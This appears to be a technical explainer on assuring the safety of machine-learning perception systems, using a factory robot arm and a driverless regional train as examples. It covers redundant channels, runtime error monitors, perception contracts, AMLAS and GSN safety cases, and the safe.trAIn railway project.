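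### The machine learning constituent

Faults like the swapped colours arise between components, so testing each component separately may not reveal them. The draft aviation guideline ED-324/ARP6983 therefore defines a "machine learning constituent", which developers and assessors treat as a single entity. It comprises one or more models and the data processing they need to run, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting the guideline.

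In the helicopter, the constituent checks that the inputs lie within the ODD, scales them to a common range, runs the network and converts the output to a weight in kilograms. For the robot, it would include resizing the image and removing overlapping boxes, so its requirements can refer to a worker in a camera image instead of an array of numbers inside the program.

A constituent can contain several hardware and software items or form part of a single one. If an accelerator runs most of the network and the main processor runs the rest, neither produces a complete detection to compare with the trained model's. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that developers must integrate the items before they can verify that the detections match. Existing aviation standards still apply to the individual items, DO-178C to software and DO-254 to hardware.

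The committee's presentation treats faults in sensors, graphics processors and memory as random hardware failures. That is appropriate for flipped bits and worn parts, but a chip's failure rate does not cover systematic faults in a camera's image-processing software, so developers still have to look for those.

### New hardware, same weights

Manufacturers may have to replace a processor or camera while the robot is still in production. EASA requires an impact analysis for any change to the inference platform, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Even if the weights are identical, the evidence that depended on the old platform needs to be reviewed.

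| Change | What developers need to reassess |
| --- | --- |
| New compiler version or setting | Match with the reference model, and timing |
| New processor or accelerator | The same, plus fault rates, protections and supported operations |
| Lower numerical precision | The same as for a new compiler, plus the acceptance test and the overflow limits |
| New camera or image processing | Whether the training and test images still represent what the network receives, and the acceptance test |

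For the first two changes, the dataset and the reference model's test results remain valid if the new device reproduces that model's outputs. After a camera change, the developers need new labelled images from the new camera to find out whether the network still detects people well enough. Replaying stored images on the robot's computer cannot show this, because those images never pass through the new lens. Every output may match the old one bit for bit even if the network detects people less well with the new camera.

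## Backup channels and runtime monitors

Even on a perfect inference platform, the network will miss some people. A robot can be safer than its network if another component stops the arm in those cases, or if the arm's safety does not depend on the network. The choice between these designs determines how much developers have to prove about the network.

### Three uses of AI

The technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers networks that work inside a safety function, networks that control equipment guarded by a conventional safety function, and networks that engineers use only while developing a safety function.

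| Use | Example with the robot | What the developers have to show about the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the safety function | The network decides whether the arm stops | It meets its share of the target failure rate |
| Guarded by a conventional safety function | The network steers the arm, and a light curtain stops it | It cannot interfere with the light curtain |
| Only in development | The network proposes labels for training images | Its output is right, or engineers check it |

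The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical national edition of the report, contains a finer scale. Usage level A covers AI that runs in the safety-related system, and level B covers AI that only helps to develop it. Both levels have subdivisions. For example, a network that decides when the arm stops is at A1, while one that only runs diagnostics is at A2. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it indirectly. Level D covers AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

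Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose a light curtain fails to react once in every 10,000 times someone breaks the beam. If people break it once a month, the curtain fails about once in 830 years. If a network moves the arm's work closer to the walkway and people now break the beam every day, the same curtain fails about once in 27 years.

The scale also has three technology classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, which can include the software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no adequate methods were known in 2024. Deep networks usually belong to class II or III. Developers can use class III technology, or let a network keep learning during use, only at level D, so they have good reasons to keep the network out of the safety function if they can.

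### A motion detector beside the person detector

Kurzidem and colleagues cannot easily rely on a light curtain, because their robot has to stop for people but keep working when a driverless cart passes with goods, and a light curtain cannot distinguish the two. Three ceiling cameras watch the arm from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may be visible to another. A conventional motion detector also runs as a fallback for people the network misses.

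A motion detector finds regions that change from one image to the next. It needs no definition of "person", so it can detect a worker in a fire-protection suit whom the network does not recognise. But it also detects moving carts, so if movement alone stops the arm, every passing cart will stop it. Developers could make the system ignore movement inside any box that the network labels as a cart, but it might then miss a worker who walks close beside a cart or whom the network mislabels as one.

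The motion detector also misses people who keep still. A collapsed worker is motionless and lying in a pose that the network detects poorly, so both channels may fail. One remedy would be to keep the arm stopped after any detected movement until the cameras show that the person has left.

Both programs depend on the same cameras. If the picture freezes while the hall is empty, neither the network nor the motion detector will detect a person who enters afterwards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* includes frozen frames and delays among the faults that corrupt data before a system combines its sensors. It also describes faults that weather and worn parts cause together, which look like ordinary clutter, so the system may accept the bad data. Numbering the images in sequence would reveal a frozen picture. Adding a radar would help against glare, but not against a fault in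 the computer that receives both signals.

### What independence is worth

Suppose each of two channels misses one in 1,000 people who approach the arm, and the arm stops if either channel reports someone. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in a million entries (0.001 × 0.001). At ten entries an hour, this gives 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is at the limit for performance level b.

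Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause that defeats both channels at once:

P(both miss) = 0.05 · 0.001 + (0.95 · 0.001)² = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

This rate is about 51 times the rate for independent channels. Almost all of it comes from the common cause, even though 95% of the misses are independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss | Compared with independent channels |
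| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |

Adding a third channel barely helps if the same cause can defeat all three. If 5% of each channel's failures come from such a shared cause, the third channel lowers the combined failure rate only from 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵.

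Developers therefore have to measure how often the channels fail together. They can collect the people the network has missed and count how many the second channel also missed. If the second channel detected all of about 60 such people, developers could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of the people the network misses. If the network misses one person per 1,000 entries, collecting 60 misses takes about 60,000 entries. Supporting the full claim of one in a million would take 3,000 misses, none of them shared, and thus three million entries, as many as a direct test of the whole system. Redundancy makes the system safer, but it does not reduce the number of entries needed to prove a very low failure rate by testing alone. Developers could collect misses faster by staging situations in which the network is known to miss people, as long as the staged misses resemble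 those that occur in the factory.

The rule for combining channels also matters. The next table assumes that each channel misses 0.1% of people and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and that the channels' errors are independent.

| The arm stops if | People missed | False stops in empty scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel alone reports a person | 0.1% | 1% |
| Either of two does | 0.0001% | 2% |
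| Both of two do | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three do | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

A system that stops on a majority vote of three channels misses three times as many people as one that stops when either of two channels detects someone, but it makes far fewer false stops. Majority voting is therefore attractive for a car on a motorway, where a needless emergency stop is itself dangerous. For the robot, stopping on either alarm is safer.

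All these figures are unreliable when the channels are three copies of one network, or three networks trained on the same images. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition lists ways to make channels differ more, including separate teams and different labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors and kinds of AI. Changing only the network's structure is probably among the weaker options, because networks with different structures still learn the same label errors.

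### Safety envelopes and fallback states

A safety envelope lets the network choose any action within limits that a conventional program enforces. For example, a laser scanner could stop the arm whenever anything comes within two metres, while the network slows the arm when it sees a person within five metres. If the network misses someone, the arm still stops at two metres, before it can hurt them, but it stops abruptly because it hasn't slowed down first.

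The limits for a moving vehicle have to account for its speed. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s, so a fixed minimum distance would be too long at one speed or too short at the other. Engineers instead calculate the set of positions and speeds from which a conventional controller can still avoid a collision. The supervising program hands control to that controller before the car leaves the set.

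The program still has to know where the obstacle is. If the obstacle's distance comes from the network, the envelope protects against a bad steering or speed command but not against a missed pedestrian. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, if engineers make the limits too simple, the system behaves like the limiter and loses the benefit of the network.

Every design also needs a safe state to switch to. For many machines, this means turning off the power. The robot lifts gearboxes, so its brakes have to hold the load when the power goes off. A car in fast traffic needs a simpler controller that can bring it to the roadside, and the car has to switch to that controller while there is still time to get there.

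### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can trigger this switch when the network seems likely to be wrong. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the possible gaps with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from so few images. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign that is common in the training data, because of how developers set up the training. A monitor that compares inputs with the training data may catch the first two signs, but it is unlikely to catch the third because that sign resembles the training data.

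*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway during landing. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the network. The network made an error in 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for the position of the box it draws around the runway. The table converts the results into shares of the images with and without an error.

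| Monitor | What it checks | Errors caught | Correct images rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ODD | Whether the aircraft's position and angle fit the permitted approach | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input | Brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges | 20% | 19% |
| Network behaviour | Whether values inside the network resemble those from correct detections | 20% | 8% |
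| All three together | | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of the images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. The first two monitors did little better on these images. All three together caught about half the errors, but they also rejected so many good images that the error rate among the accepted ones fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

The results changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With the strongest artificial noise, the network failed on 82% of the images and the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected all of them. The behaviour monitor caught only 6% of the failures, probably because the noise also distorted the internal values it relied on. The unfamiliar-input monitor was also unreliable, since with the weakest noise it rejected nearly every image although the network was still right on 68% of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of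 the errors.

Detecting unusual images is therefore a different problem from detecting wrong outputs, and a monitor designed for one may be poor at the other. Checking whether conditions are inside the ODD is still worthwhile, because developers have evidence only for conditions inside it. These monitors assess one image at a time, so detecting gradual changes across a fleet requires records collected over months.

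### Estimating uncertainty and predicting misses

Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is. The simplest measure is the confidence value for each bounding box. Developers can also train several networks and measure how much they disagree, or run one network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and measure how much its answers vary. Confidence values work badly for detecting missed people, because a missed person may have no box and so no confidence value.

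Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, found that a detector's confidence can be misleading. They tried to predict whether a detector for laser-scanner data had missed any road user in a corridor ahead of the car. A monitor based on the highest confidence value in each frame did worse than chance. They suggest this is probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and therefore have a higher maximum confidence.

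One monitor reads summary statistics from inside the detector over four successive frames. Its test set had 6,019 frames, and the detector missed at least one object in 918 of them.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms in the other frames |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 80% setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in 55% of all frames, and only about one alarm in five would be correct. Alarms would be too frequent for a car to brake at each one. Using several frames helped, since a monitor using only one had 82% false alarms at the 95% setting. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation rather than a standalone safety mechanism.

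Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report better results for people in photographs. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. They trained it on images in which the detector had found everyone and images in which it had missed someone. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of people found in the images the monitor accepted rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs reached only about 65%, which again suggests that most misses occur in ordinary-looking images.

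With this monitor, the detector still missed about one person in six in the images the system accepted. Part of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, so a photograph of 20 people is much more likely to be unsafe than a portrait. The monitor may be less useful on the robot, which usually has one or two people nearby. It also runs a second large network on every image, which may be too slow for the robot.

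A monitor can also account for the surroundings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. The method starts from a hazard, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian, and traces it back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed. A probability model combines these conditions with what is known about the data and the network. While the car drives, the model estimates how likely the obstacle detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

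They also refine the limits of the ODD by learning rules from simulated drives. Some of the published rules conflict. Under the same lighting conditions, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy, and some combinations of fog and rain meet the conditions of both rules. An engineer has to find and resolve such conflicts before a monitor can use the rules.

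### Shared blind spots

Monitors that learn from the same data as the network tend to fail in the same places. For example, the network learned to miss half-hidden workers because annotators had overlooked them. When developers prepare examples for the monitor, they compare the network's boxes with the same faulty labels, find no difference and mark the image as safe. The monitor therefore learns to accept the network's output in scenes where the network misses someone.

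Missing images cause a similar problem. If nobody photographed the night shift, the monitor has no examples of how the network fails then. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their monitor to give a warning by default when it receives something new, since its two sets of values should then no longer match. This worked only partly. The share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average in cartoons, sketches and other unusual images, and from 66.1% to 71.4% in images of bad weather.

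The robot's developers also trained its monitor and detector on the same photographs. A detector usually makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones, so a monitor trained on those errors may have too few examples of the misses that occur in use. The developers could train the monitor on separate images labeled by a different team. They should then test it on people the detector has missed, as they would test a second channel.

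### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong a network may be by setting a range of permitted outputs for every true situation. The network's output must always fall within this range, and the controller must stay safe for every output in it.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the contract allows an error of up to 20% of the true distance. If the car is 20 m away, the estimate may be from 16 m to 24 m. While driving, however, the controller receives only the estimate. If the estimate is 20 m, the true distance could be from 16.7 m to 25 m. To be safe, the controller can use 16.7 m as the distance.

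Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use this idea to correct a network's estimates during driving in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. They estimate the possible true states from about 5,000 recorded examples and pass the riskiest of these states to the controller. They prove that the vehicle stays safe if the contract holds and a few other conditions are met, for example that the controller would be safe with perfect perception.

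Simulator tests of the method covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks, it completed only the nine in clear weather and either hit the car ahead or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73%, and kept the original nine safe. In those 33 scenarios, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

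The contract did not hold in the 12 remaining failures, so they do not contradict the proof. On separate test data, the true state lay within the estimated range in only 91.2% of cases, so about one estimate in eleven violated the proof's assumption. The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the same perception networks, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe under one steering method but only six of 15 under another.

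Contracts suit networks that estimate a quantity, but they are harder to use for a network that may report nothing. If the robot's network reports no person, the hall may be empty or the network may have missed a crouching worker. A controller that always assumes the riskier case would never let the arm move. To rule out a missed worker, developers would have to show that the network almost never misses anyone, which is the original problem.

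### The cost of false stops

If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the 288,000 images that the robot's camera takes in a shift, it raises 2,880 false alarms, or one every ten seconds. For only one false stop per shift, the false-alarm rate has to fall to one in 288,000 images. Developers can require several alarms in a row, but this delays the stop, and false alarms tend to persist from frame to frame, as misses do.

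Most of a monitor's alarms will be false if the network rarely makes errors. Suppose the network makes an error in one image in 1,000, and the monitor catches 80% of the errors but also raises an alarm on 5% of the images the network gets right. In 100,000 images, the monitor catches 80 errors and raises 4,995 false alarms. It also reduces the miss rate only by a factor of five, whereas an independent channel that misses one person in 1,000 would reduce it by a factor of 1,000. A second sensor is therefore usually a better choice than a monitor.

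False stops can also undermine safety, because people lose trust in a system that constantly raises the alarm. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. The runway and laser-scanner results support this conclusion, and even the more accurate monitor for photographs would interrupt the robot far too often if every alarm stopped the arm.

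### Whether a good backup makes the network unnecessary

When a conventional channel can guarantee safety by itself, the benefit of adding a network depends on whether the network can only add stops or can also cancel them. In the design with the laser scanner, the network can only slow the arm earlier. The scanner alone keeps people safe, and the network prevents some abrupt stops. Developers then need little evidence about the network, but the arm also stops for every cart that comes within two metres, because the network cannot cancel the scanner's stops.

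The Fraunhofer cell is designed to avoid those stops. The arm can keep working beside a cart only if some component classifies the moving object as not a person. If the network does this, an error can injure someone, so the developers still have to prove the network's reliability. A conventional backup can lower the reliability required by covering some of the dangerous cases, but the developers need evidence for the cases in which the network overrides the backup.

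In this hall, the objection may well be right. The factory owns the carts and could fit them with transmitters that identify them to the robot, so that the arm stops for anything that moves without one. A worker walking right beside a cart would still need separate protection. A car cannot rely on pedestrians, dogs and blowing plastic bags to carry transmitters, so if it has to tell them apart, it has no comparably simple alternative to a network.

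## Building the safety argument

By this stage, the robot's developers have derived a requirement, checked their data, tested the network and measured how often the backup channels fail together with it. An assurance case explains why all this makes the arm safe, so that an assessor doesn't have to work it out from a stack of reports. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

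### A small argument for an obstacle detector

Engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw the safety argument for a system such as a driverless train that has to detect people on the track. GSN has a symbol for each kind of statement. A goal is a claim that can be true or false. A strategy explains how the engineers split a claim into smaller ones. They keep splitting until a piece of evidence, called a solution, can support each claim directly. Context and assumptions record the conditions under which the claims hold.

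| Element | Symbol | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The detector reports at least 99% of people on the track early enough for the train to stop |
| Context C1 | Rounded rectangle | The ODD: one regional line, day and night, at up to 100 km/h |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | A report from 600 m away is early enough |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argue from a test, and from how well the test represents the ODD |
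| Goal G2 | Rectangle | In the test conditions, the detector misses fewer than 1% of people at 600 m |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Test report: 300 independent encounters without a miss |
| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The test conditions represent the ODD |
| Solution Sn2 | Circle | Sampling record: how the developers drew the 300 encounters at random from the ODD |

The test report supports G2, because a detector that misses 1% of people would have only about a 5% chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss. The report alone is not enough for G1, which also needs the sampling record to show that the 300 encounters did not all take place on sunny mornings.

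The assumed braking rate matters as much as the evidence. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 m to stop from 100 km/h, which leaves the system less than two seconds to react. On slippery rails, the train might brake at only 0.5 m/s² and need about 770 m. It would then hit the person, even though both pieces of evidence would be as good as before.

Another notation, claims–arguments–evidence, has a separate element for the rule that connects the evidence to the claim (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). For the train, the rule is that a miss rate measured on a random sample also holds for the ODD from which the sample came. Once the engineers write the rule down, an assessor can challenge it, for example by asking whether they drew the whole sample in summer.

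### The six stages of AMLAS

A complete argument has far more claims, and many of them recur from one network to the next. Engineers therefore reuse patterns, which are arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. AMLAS, developed at the University of York, provides a pattern for each of six stages of development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. Developers fill in the pattern at each stage, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the network.

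| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the network's task | Safety requirements for the network's task |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements from stage 1; the system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness; results of checking them |
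| 3. Data management | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log of how developers made them; results of checking them |
| 4. Model learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The trained model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model; the measurable requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the data used |
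| 6. Deployment | The model; the system and environment descriptions; the specification of the inference platform | A log of deployment assumptions; a report on the platform; integration test results |

The requirements in stage 1 contain no machine learning terms. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's object detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 m away, in their correct positions. The same requirement could apply to a radar. If a conventional component provides redundancy, developers can give the network a less demanding requirement at this stage. Stage 1 also contains the most far-reaching assumption in AMLAS, that the hazard analysis has found the right safety requirements. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption.

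Paterson and colleagues use the same stop-sign detector as the BSI use case, but they state the limit on false detections more clearly. In stage 1, they require the probability of a false stop sign to be below 1% in each frame. In stage 2, developers translate the stage 1 requirements into requirements for the model, here the minimum mAP of 0.90. To check the translation, experts review it, or engineers simulate a system that meets the new requirements.

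The three datasets in stage 3 have different purposes. Developers train the network on the development data, compare candidate models on the internal test data and leave the verification data untouched until they consider a model ready for release. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. If several candidate models meet the requirements in stage 4, the developers choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections.

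Verification data should overrepresent difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. This helps testers find weaknesses, but they still need a random sample, as in the acceptance test, to estimate the miss rate on the road. In stage 6, testers repeat the verification on the vehicle's hardware, because converting the model may have changed its outputs. If the results are poor at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one.

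Teams have applied AMLAS to SMIRK's pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alert system and software that recommends treatment doses for sepsis. These cases show that people can follow the method, but showing that it leads to safer networks would require a comparison with teams that don't use it. How to define precise metrics for the safety requirements is also an open question, according to Paterson and colleagues.

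In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) note that although SMIRK has a very restricted ODD, its safety argument is huge and may not be complete. They also consider AMLAS generic because it does not start from the known weaknesses of neural networks.

### Arguing that a driverless train is safe

Zeller and Schnitzer work at Siemens, which led the German research project safe.trAIn from January 2022 to March 2025. Its 16 partners included research institutes, standards bodies and three TÜV assessment companies. Driverless metros already run on closed tracks, but regional trains cross open country, where drivers watch for obstacles. The project developed a system to take over this task in two use cases: detecting people on the track, and heavy objects, such as fallen trees, that could injure passengers in a collision.

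Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* that the partners wanted to show how a safety case could work, not to produce a complete one. They meant to do this mainly with tests in a simulated environment, because test runs on a working railway are difficult to arrange.

The safety target is that the system may fail in at most 1% of the cases in which it is needed, according to Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*. If a train encounters a person on the track once in 1,000 operating hours, this allows one miss in 100,000 hours. The argument for meeting the target has five pillars:

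- a development process adapted to machine learning
- redundancy between different sensors, and between AI and conventional detectors
- an understanding of why the detectors give the right answers
- tests with real and simulated data
- monitoring during operation

Strength in one pillar is supposed to compensate for weakness in another. This makes the argument flexible but also makes it hard to tell when a pillar is too weak.

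For the development process, the partners listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness, and set out to show that they had dealt with each one. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the method on a network that marks the track in camera images.

| Step | Example for the track detector |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Choose a relevant concern | Inaccurate labels |
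| 2. Break it down into goals | The developers know how much label errors affect performance |
| 3. Set a requirement that is either met or not | A detector trained on accurate labels and one trained on inaccurate labels differ in score by at most ε |
| 4. Produce the evidence | Train both detectors and compare them on accurately labelled test images |

The result also depends on what counts as a correct label. One annotator might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track, so the developers need a written definition first.

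Schnitzer and colleagues leave the value of ε and the other thresholds to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. They acknowledge that it may be unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole train. As with the BSI use case, the argument has a clear structure, but an assessor cannot yet check whether the thresholds are strict enough.

A similar requirement limits the difference between the detector's average scores on real and simulated images. A detector could meet it while failing on different images in each set. Schnitzer and colleagues consider comparing average scores insufficient, so they also compare how the network's neurons respond to the two kinds of image.

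Zeller describes a test of whether a network had learned the concepts "human on rail" and "vehicle on rail" as parts of its "obstacle" class. It had learned both, but their scores were identical, which suggested that the network was relying on something the images had in common. If that was the track or the background, the network could score well in tests while making the same kind of mistake as recognising bears by the snow behind them.

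### Fitting the argument to railway approval

The partners could keep the existing approval rules for the train as a whole. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the final report from TÜV Rheinland's rail subsidiary, concludes that the European regulation on railway risk assessment and the standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply unchanged, even if some components use machine learning.

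The software standard, EN 50716, explicitly advises against machine learning at SIL 1 to SIL 4. Developers who use it anyway must justify the deviation for their particular application. They also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements for development activities and documents. No ready-made set of measures exists for any SIL. According to Röhrig, developers can borrow measures from ISO/IEC TR 5469 or adapt ISO/PAS 8800, but they must show in each case that the measures are effective enough for the required SIL.

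The risk regulation gives developers three ways to justify a safety target: follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, a review from HTW Berlin and the consultancy samoconsult, Thomas and Conrad (2025) find no accepted code of practice for machine learning. They also consider driverless metros too different to serve as a comparison.

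This leaves the human driver as a possible reference, but researchers disagree about how well drivers perform. A simple assumption of one driver error per 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target. However, according to an accident analysis cited by Thomas and Conrad, drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. If so, a 1% failure limit is much stricter than "as good as a driver". Some of the other collisions probably happen because the train cannot stop in time, though, and a better detector would not always prevent those. Accounts of safe.trAIn also differ on where its 1% target came from, with Zeller presenting it as a comparison with the driver and Thomas and Conrad listing it under explicit risk estimation.

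### What remained open

Zeller and Schnitzer report suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. They dismiss one, a change in what counts as an obstacle, on the grounds that people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. That is easier to defend for people than for the objects around them, as the arrival of electric scooters showed for road vehicles. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with the remaining four concerns:

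| Concern | What was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic data | Sufficient proof that the gap between simulated and real images does no harm |
| Corner cases | A way to find the rare, difficult situations in the ODD, and a reliable monitor for situations absent from the training data |
| Uncertainty | The project did not work on this |
| Data drift | Methods exist, but nobody had applied them to the train |

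The gap in synthetic data is especially serious because the partners planned to demonstrate safety mainly in simulation.

TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the final report of a partner that assessed the example safety case, concludes that the approach seems suitable in principle but that developers need to carry it out more completely and thoroughly, especially when they claim that a measure is effective. The detectors did not yet have the required range of 600 m. The project also had not examined whether the training tools were reliable, although a tool error is harder to notice in a trained network than in ordinary software. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an article from the institute that led the work on the safety case, concludes more optimistically that the project demonstrated how to develop and validate trustworthy AI for railways. TÜV NORD's assessment supports only the weaker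 conclusion that the project found a promising way to organise the evidence.

Thomas and Conrad identify gaps in traceability, test coverage and human review that affect any trained network. As a partial remedy, they suggest dividing the ODD into many small "micro-ODDs", each with its own requirement, training images and tests. An assessor could then trace a requirement such as "detect people at dusk in rain" to the images and results that support it. This does not solve structural coverage, and the number of tests grows with the number of micro-ODDs. Thomas and Conrad expect networks to reach only low integrity levels on their own, so most safety-critical systems will also need redundancy.

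A narrower ODD would make several of these problems easier. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the related project AutomatedTrain covers driverless shunting without passengers at up to 40 km/h. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a train needs about 90 m to stop from that speed instead of 550 m.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assurance case usually ends in a claim that is either true or false, so a decision-maker may want to know how likely it is to be true. *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for building such cases, expresses that likelihood as a probability, after a check that the argument is logically sound and complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to a claim about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and suggests that the probability can help identify which doubts matter most and when developers have done enough work.

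In the train's argument, suppose the assessors are 95% confident in G2, the miss rate, and 90% confident in G3, that the test represents the ODD. If the two doubts are independent, confidence that both claims are true is

0.95 · 0.90 = 0.855

Raising confidence in G2 to 99% would take about 460 faultless encounters instead of 300 and increase the result to 0.891. Better evidence about the sampling might raise confidence in G3 to 95%, which would increase the result to 0.903. On these figures, the developers should work on the sampling first.

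A single probability does not show whether the assessors have found a problem or simply know too little. Subjective Logic separates the two by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With no other information, half of the uncertainty counts in favour of the claim:

probability = belief + ½ · uncertainty

An assessor with a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 reaches the same value, 0.9, as one with a belief of 0.9 and a disbelief of 0.1. The first needs more evidence, whereas the second has found a reason to doubt the claim. The numbers can also come from test results. For *n* trials, the uncertainty is 2/(*n* + 2), as in Herd and colleagues' estimates for separate weather conditions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses this logic to update confidence while a system is operating.

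A larger argument is a harder test for such methods. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that the developers have dealt with each of safe.trAIn's 22 concerns. Their confidence that the developers have dealt with all of them depends on how the doubts are related:

| Relationship between the doubts | Confidence in all 22 claims |
| --- | --- |
| If one claim is false, all are | 95% |
| The doubts are independent | 32% |
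| The doubts overlap as little as possible | 0% |

The method therefore allows any result from 0% to 95% unless somebody knows how the doubts are related. The result also depends on how the concerns are grouped. If the engineers grouped the same concerns under five headings and the assessors gave each heading 95%, the result assuming independence would rise from 32% to 77% with no new evidence. Similarly, if two reports describe the same 300 encounters and an assessor counts them as 600, the calculated uncertainty falls by half.

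Engineers can avoid some of these errors by recording which evidence comes from the same source and calculating the result for several kinds of dependence. But no formula can account for a claim that nobody included. If the argument for the train omits slippery rails, the result stays at 0.855 however often the rails are slippery. Numbers are therefore useful for comparing doubts within one argument, but a rule such as "approve at 90%" would reward engineers for leaving doubts out.

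### How a convincing argument can be wrong

Engineers who start with the claim that a train is safe tend to look for evidence that supports it and explain away evidence that does not. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can encourage this confirmation bias, because the core symbols that Paterson and colleagues list include one for evidence in favour of a claim but none for evidence against it.

Evidence can also be sound without supporting the claim above it. In the stop-sign example, one requirement is that every bounding box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. As evidence, Paterson and colleagues cite the annotators' training, particularly in labelling partly hidden vehicles individually. That training has little to do with signs, although they also mention random checks of the boxes, which are relevant. The example is only an illustration, but six researchers and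 a scientific journal missed the mismatch.

Another part of the example is meant to show that the detector performs as well in fog as a highly competent driver. The test measures how much fog it takes to bring the detector's score below 0.90, but no drivers are tested for comparison.

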